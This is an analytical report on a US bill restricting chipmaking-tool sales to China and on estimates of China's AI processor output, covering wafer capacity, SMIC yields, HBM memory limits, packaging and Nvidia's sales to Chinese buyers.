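There is no clear sign that the bill set off a rush to buy scanners. China's share of ASML's system sales fell in the second quarter of 2026, while Congress was considering the bill. But scanners take a long time to deliver, and the Dutch government has to license each sale, so a rise in orders might not show in ASML's sales yet.

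### The case for the bill and the objections

Supporters argue that chipmaking tools are the one part of the AI supply chain that China cannot soon replace. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without them "China can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). His claim is too broad for chipmaking equipment as a whole, since Chinese companies already sell many etching and deposition machines. It is much closer to the truth for immersion scanners, since Aishengna's are few and unproven.

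The sponsors also want to stop American toolmakers from losing business to foreign rivals that can sell and service tools in China that American companies can't. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That figure is too high for ASML in 2026, because ASML expects all its business in China to provide only about 20% of its revenue.

The Dutch government objects to the US claim over Dutch companies. Trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, and Dutch diplomats made the same argument in Washington, according to a reader's summary of the minister's letters posted below ChinaTalk's article. The Netherlands still joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, in June, while the disagreement over the bill continued (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax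 Silica Alliance in key win*).

European Union members keep the authority to set and enforce their own export controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that this could expose the Netherlands in particular, which relies on critical imports from China, to Chinese retaliation.

The sponsors reply that the bill puts diplomacy first and lets allies avoid US controls by adopting their own. Critics can point to 1982, when the Reagan administration used sanctions to try to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to resume work, and the United States withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison imperfect because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and because European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. A ban on equipment sales, by contrast,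 mainly threatens the revenue of a few companies.

China condemned the plan to add the measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components. ChinaTalk suggests that the White House might limit the damage by telling Beijing that Congress had left the administration no choice.

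The supply of memory for phones, computers and AI could also tighten. If CXMT lost a tenth of its scanner time and had no spare scanners, its expected output of 350,000 wafers a month would fall by about 35,000. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would protect the large memory plants that South Korean companies run in China, but not CXMT or YMTC.

A cutoff could also speed up Chinese toolmaking, because factories that cannot buy or maintain ASML scanners would have to use domestic ones and help improve them. ChinaTalk takes this risk more seriously for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already close to what advanced factories need. To counter the risk, the bill would also restrict Chinese toolmakers, including their access to foreign components. Aishengna's scanner still contains critical Japanese parts, so the bill could increase demand for the machine while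 making it harder to build. The effect would depend largely on whether Japan stopped supplying those parts and how quickly Chinese companies could replace them.

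## How many AI chips the planned wafers would make

Nikkei Asia's sources say China's chipmakers are expanding mainly to supply AI processors, but the reported targets are in wafers rather than chips. The number of processors made from each wafer depends on die size, the share of dies that work, the number of dies in each processor and losses in packaging.

### Dies per wafer

A common formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

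dies per wafer = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second subtracts the dies that the wafer's edge cuts off, which are a larger share of the total when dies are big.

Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. The formula gives about 80 of these dies per 300 mm wafer (106.3 − 25.8). A Morgan Stanley report gives 78, according to 莊 of the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 143 of these dies fit on a wafer.

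Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

### Estimates of SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the press estimates are second-hand. In November 2024 TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) put the 910C's yield at 20%, a figure it took from a newspaper that cited Reuters. Three months later the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips from 20% to nearly 40% in a year. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the matter. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) adds that the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60%.

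Morgan Stanley was less optimistic and put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 30% in 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took that figure from a snippet that a social media user shared.

The simple yield model Y = e^(−AD), where Y is the yield and A is the die area, can be used to convert these figures into a defect density D and then to estimate the yield for the Ascend 950's smaller dies.

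| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Origin | Fatal defects per cm² | Implied yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reuters, November 2024 | 0.24 | 38% |
| 30% | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 0.18 | 48% |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 60% (Huawei's goal) | Financial Times, February 2025 | 0.08 | 74% |

The table treats each reported yield as the share of individual dies that work, but the Financial Times may have meant the share of finished processors. If Huawei packaged pairs of dies without testing them first, a 40% yield of processors would mean that about 63% of the dies worked (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). Some of the 910Cs may also have contained TSMC dies, in which case the reported yields partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

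None of these figures is for the Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on its newer N+3 process. N+3 may have a higher defect density, at least at first. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (February 2026) reported that 7nm yields were reducing SMIC's profit margins. Wccftech reports an anonymous tipster's claim that a SMIC 5nm process yields 60% to 70%, but it also quotes another leaker whose source said the claim was made up.

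### From a wafer to finished processors

The next table uses 20% and 60% as its low and high cases, along with the matching yields for the smaller dies. It also assumes, as Epoch AI does, that one processor in five fails during packaging.

| Per wafer (low yield / high yield) | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies | 16 / 48 | 54 / 105 |
| Pairs of working dies | 8 / 24 | 27 / 53 |
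| Finished processors | 6 / 19 | 22 / 42 |
| H100-equivalents | 5 / 15 | 11 / 21 |

Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The Ascend 950 reaches about half the H100's speed and the 910C about 80%. Smaller dies therefore increase the number of processors per wafer more than they increase the total computing power.

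The simple model probably understates the number of usable dies, because Huawei can switch off the damaged parts of a die and still sell it. But the comparison with the H100 probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so programs reach a smaller share of the chips' peak speed.

### Processors from 20,000, 100,000 and 600,000 wafers a month

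Phone processors use the same SMIC lines as AI chips. STEEL Team and colleagues measured the Kirin 9030 die at about 140 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 449 dies of that size, and 320 to 403 of them would work at the defect densities used above. If Huawei, which ships tens of millions of phones, needs 30 million processors a year, making them would take 6,200 to 7,800 wafers a month.

Laptop and server processors need wafers too. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has its server processors and networking chips made at TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for AI. At today's level of output, the calculation sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for everything except AI processors. This rises to 20,000 once total output reaches 100,000 wafers a month.

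At 600,000 wafers a month, Chinese foundries could also supply phone makers that now buy chips made by TSMC. Even 300 million phone processors a year would need 62,000 to 78,000 wafers a month, so the calculation includes an allowance of 100,000 for phones. These allowances are assumptions, and so is treating the reported figures as monthly.

| Advanced wafers a month | Wafers for AI | Ascend 950-class processors a year | H100-equivalents a year |
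|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 2.6–5.0 million | 1.3–2.5 million |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 21–40 million | 11–20 million |
| 600,000 | 500,000 | 132–252 million | 66–126 million |

If the 2030 target means 500,000 additional wafers a year, China would make about 142,000 wafers a month in total. If 120,000 of those monthly wafers were used for AI chips, it could make 32 to 60 million AI processors a year.

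Huawei plans much faster processors by 2030, but they won't raise the computing power of each wafer by nearly as much. On Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 970, due in 2028, performs four times as well as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each processor, and Huawei would get fewer processors from the same wafers.

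JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months from starting a wafer to delivering a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware. If China first reaches 100,000 wafers a month in February 2028, the processors made from that month's wafers would arrive around October.

### Ascend output in 2026 and the comparison with Nvidia

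Estimates of Huawei's production vary, but all are lower than the 2.6 to 5.0 million processors that 10,000 wafers a month could yield. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, and as many as 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies each, that is at most 800,000 processors. Epoch AI's estimate is almost twice as high, and it notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number.

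The Chinese designer Cambricon had a separate target of about 500,000 AI chips for 2026. TrendForce quotes Bloomberg's sources as saying that up to 300,000 of these were to be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690.

| Source | What the figure covers | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Ascend output in 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ascend output in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Ascend 910C output in 2026 with only Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
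| Bloomberg, quoted by IEEE ComSoc | Huawei's plan for 2026 (from the number of dies) | Up to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ascend output in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg, quoted by TrendForce | Cambricon's target for 2026 | 500,000 |

The two forecasts for 2026 differ mostly because of memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei would soon run out of foreign HBM, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, and would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI made its forecast after Huawei had launched a version of the Ascend 950 that probably doesn't need HBM, and it expects 750,000 of those. It also expects 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory and 320,000 Ascend 950s with newer HBM.

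Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. The average Nvidia chip also has almost seven times the computing power of Huawei's average Ascend. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's chips would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

By the same measure, 100,000 wafers a month could give China the equivalent of roughly half to nine-tenths of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, China's deadline for reaching that target, and the same wafers would then equal only 11% to 20% of Nvidia's output. Making 600,000 wafers a month would provide between two-thirds and one and a quarter times Nvidia's projected 2028 output. These figures are what the wafers could yield at most, assuming there is enough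 memory and packaging for every working die.

### Who gets the wafers

Officials reportedly allocate advanced capacity to Huawei first, then to Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and smaller developers, but Nikkei Asia doesn't say how many wafers each gets. Donnie Teng, an analyst at the bank Nomura, said many chip designers were starting trial production at SMIC and that their future depended on how well local manufacturers could support them.

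The order roughly matches the companies' positions in the market. Bernstein put Huawei's share of China's AI chip market at about 23% in 2024, with MetaX and Moore Threads at around 1% each. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Cambricon supplies Alibaba's cloud business and is designing chips with it, so Alibaba also benefits from wafers that go to Cambricon.

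Cambricon cannot reach its target without more capacity from SMIC, which makes the Siyuan 590 on its N+2 process. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC would have to take that capacity from other important customers, and that demand for phone processors made on the same family of processes has also risen.

The reported output can be turned back into wafers to see whether the lines are really full. If SMIC made all the dies and Cambricon's chips use as much silicon as an Ascend 950, the 2026 figures imply:

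| Product | Processors in 2026 | Wafers a month at high yield | Wafers a month at low yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 2,100 | 4,100 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 1,900 | 5,600 |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Total | 2 million | 5,000 | 11,600 |

If SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for AI, it would have many more than it needs at the high yield but too few at the low yield. Morgan Stanley's estimate that SMIC made about 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascend, falls within this range. If SMIC's advanced capacity is closer to the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimate, it could make all these chips even at the low yield.

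The smaller designers could still run short, since Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity.

Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably mean per year, since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies the size of those in the 910C, before any losses. They expected SMIC to produce more working dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for.

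Morgan Stanley forecast that SMIC would produce at most 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027, far fewer than the national target implies. At the yields used here, that would be enough for 4.8 to 9.1 million Ascend 950s a year, still several times the reported output for 2026.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor sits idle when data arrives from memory too slowly. HBM can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory because thousands of fine wires connect it to the processor. Memory speed matters most when a language model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again and again. It matters less while the model is processing the user's question, because the chip then does more arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches.

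Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this difference, with two versions that use the same processor dies. The 950PR, for processing questions, has 128 GB of memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, for writing answers, has up to 144 GB that moves 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones, partly because a purported photo shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

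Until 2026 Huawei relied on foreign HBM. The United States announced export controls on the more advanced types on 2 December 2024, but suppliers had until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline. China's total stockpile reached 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

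Forkast attributes the 1.6 million Ascend dies reported for 2026 to this stockpile. But 13 million stacks would equip 1.6 million finished processors, which contain 3.2 million dies, so the two 1.6 million figures measure different things.

CXMT is supposed to replace the imports. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, or for 500,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get enough HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs.

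Even the lower figure may be too high. No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping processors with its own brand of HBM but did not name the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware had earlier said that Huawei developed its HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 memory jointly with CXMT. Smuggled HBM is another possible source, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of the amount highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

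CXMT has made more visible progress with ordinary memory. In September it began mass production of its fifth DRAM generation, including new LPDDR chips (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT's president credited higher capacity and rising prices, and said yields had improved. This progress helps Huawei build processors like the 950PR. It may also slow the move to HBM, because each production line CXMT converts would stop making ordinary DRAM while ordinary DRAM is scarce and profitable.

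SMIC's Zhao Haijun doesn't expect memory supply and demand to balance until mid-to-late 2028, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*. Chinese suppliers have raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, an increase that CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026) links to the cost of memory.

Huawei is also looking for memory outside CXMT. It is reportedly working with the DRAM maker SwaySure and the government on a state-backed 12-inch memory plant in Shenzhen (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). The report appeared in July 2026, so the plant is unlikely to relieve the shortage soon. Huawei still expects its next HBM-class processor, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

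Huawei's decision to build half its 2026 processors around slower memory suggests that memory is the tighter limit, because Huawei had little reason to do this if HBM was available. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials also used trade talks to ask the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Epoch AI's forecast adds little support because it assumes that HBM limits production until 2028.

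More wafers would worsen the imbalance between processors and HBM. At 80,000 AI wafers a month, China would make 21 to 40 million processors a year. If each used four HBM stacks, they would need 84 to 160 million stacks a year, at least 40 times CXMT's expected output in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM will support only about 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028, while those wafers could provide 11 to 20 million. That forecast covers only Huawei, but the HBM that other designers get won't be enough to close the gap.

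Epoch AI considers a very favourable case for 2030 in which China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is far less than the 66 to 126 million that 500,000 AI wafers a month could provide.

China could use more of the wafers by giving each processor less memory or by relying on LPDDR. Patel and colleagues think LPDDR is unsuitable for running leading models at large scale, but the 950PR suggests that it is good enough for some of the work. If designers follow that route, SMIC's wafer supply could again limit how many processors China can make.

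### Packaging

A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and HBM on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring that links them. A faulty connection can ruin the whole assembly, including working dies and memory. The Ascend 910C uses two interposers joined by a cheaper organic base, according to an analyst cited by TrendForce. Two smaller interposers are easier to make than one large one, but the wiring between them is less dense.

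Interposers also need wafers, though not advanced ones. If each Ascend 950 needed an interposer of 1,500 square millimetres (a size assumed for illustration), the formula would give about 30 interposers per wafer. Each wafer of processor dies would then require one or two interposer wafers. At 80,000 AI wafers a month, that would be 73,000 to 140,000 interposer wafers a month. SMIC's mature lines were already close to full in 2026.

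China is in a better position to expand packaging than HBM production. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI found that most of the machines for bonding dies together are free of export controls. But experience with ordinary packages doesn't guarantee high yields on large AI processors, and Patel and colleagues assume Chinese packaging yields are lower than those of the leading foreign companies.

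Packaging losses are less damaging than a shortage of HBM. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would increase the number of finished processors by 19%. However, if Huawei follows its plan to put more dies into each processor, the packages will become larger and more likely to fail.

### What Chinese buyers can get from Nvidia

Since January 2026, the United States has considered export licences for some AI chips case by case. Forkast reports that a chip must stay below limits on processing performance and memory speed, and that exporters must accept conditions such as independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments. Nvidia's H200, an improved H100 with more memory, qualifies, but its newer Blackwell processors do not.

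By December, Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. It still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, so chief executive Jensen Huang's earlier statement that Nvidia's share in China had dropped to zero can be true only of its advanced AI processors. Huang also told senators that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China.

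Huawei has taken over much of this business. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company acknowledged that reliable figures on Nvidia's share are hard to obtain. Liang (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August, but that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200.

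The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so about 900,000 H200s would match the computing power of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Renewed sales could therefore relieve the shortage much faster than a new factory. Sales would also show how much of the demand for Chinese chips comes from a lack of alternatives. Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Chinese officials have been drafting rules on H200 purchases to protect domestic suppliers, according to Nikkei Asia.

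Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did so through Oracle and Google. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that congressional leaders want to add to the US defence bill, would restrict this access and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, ByteDance will need more chips from Cambricon and Huawei, which rely on the same supply of wafers and memory.
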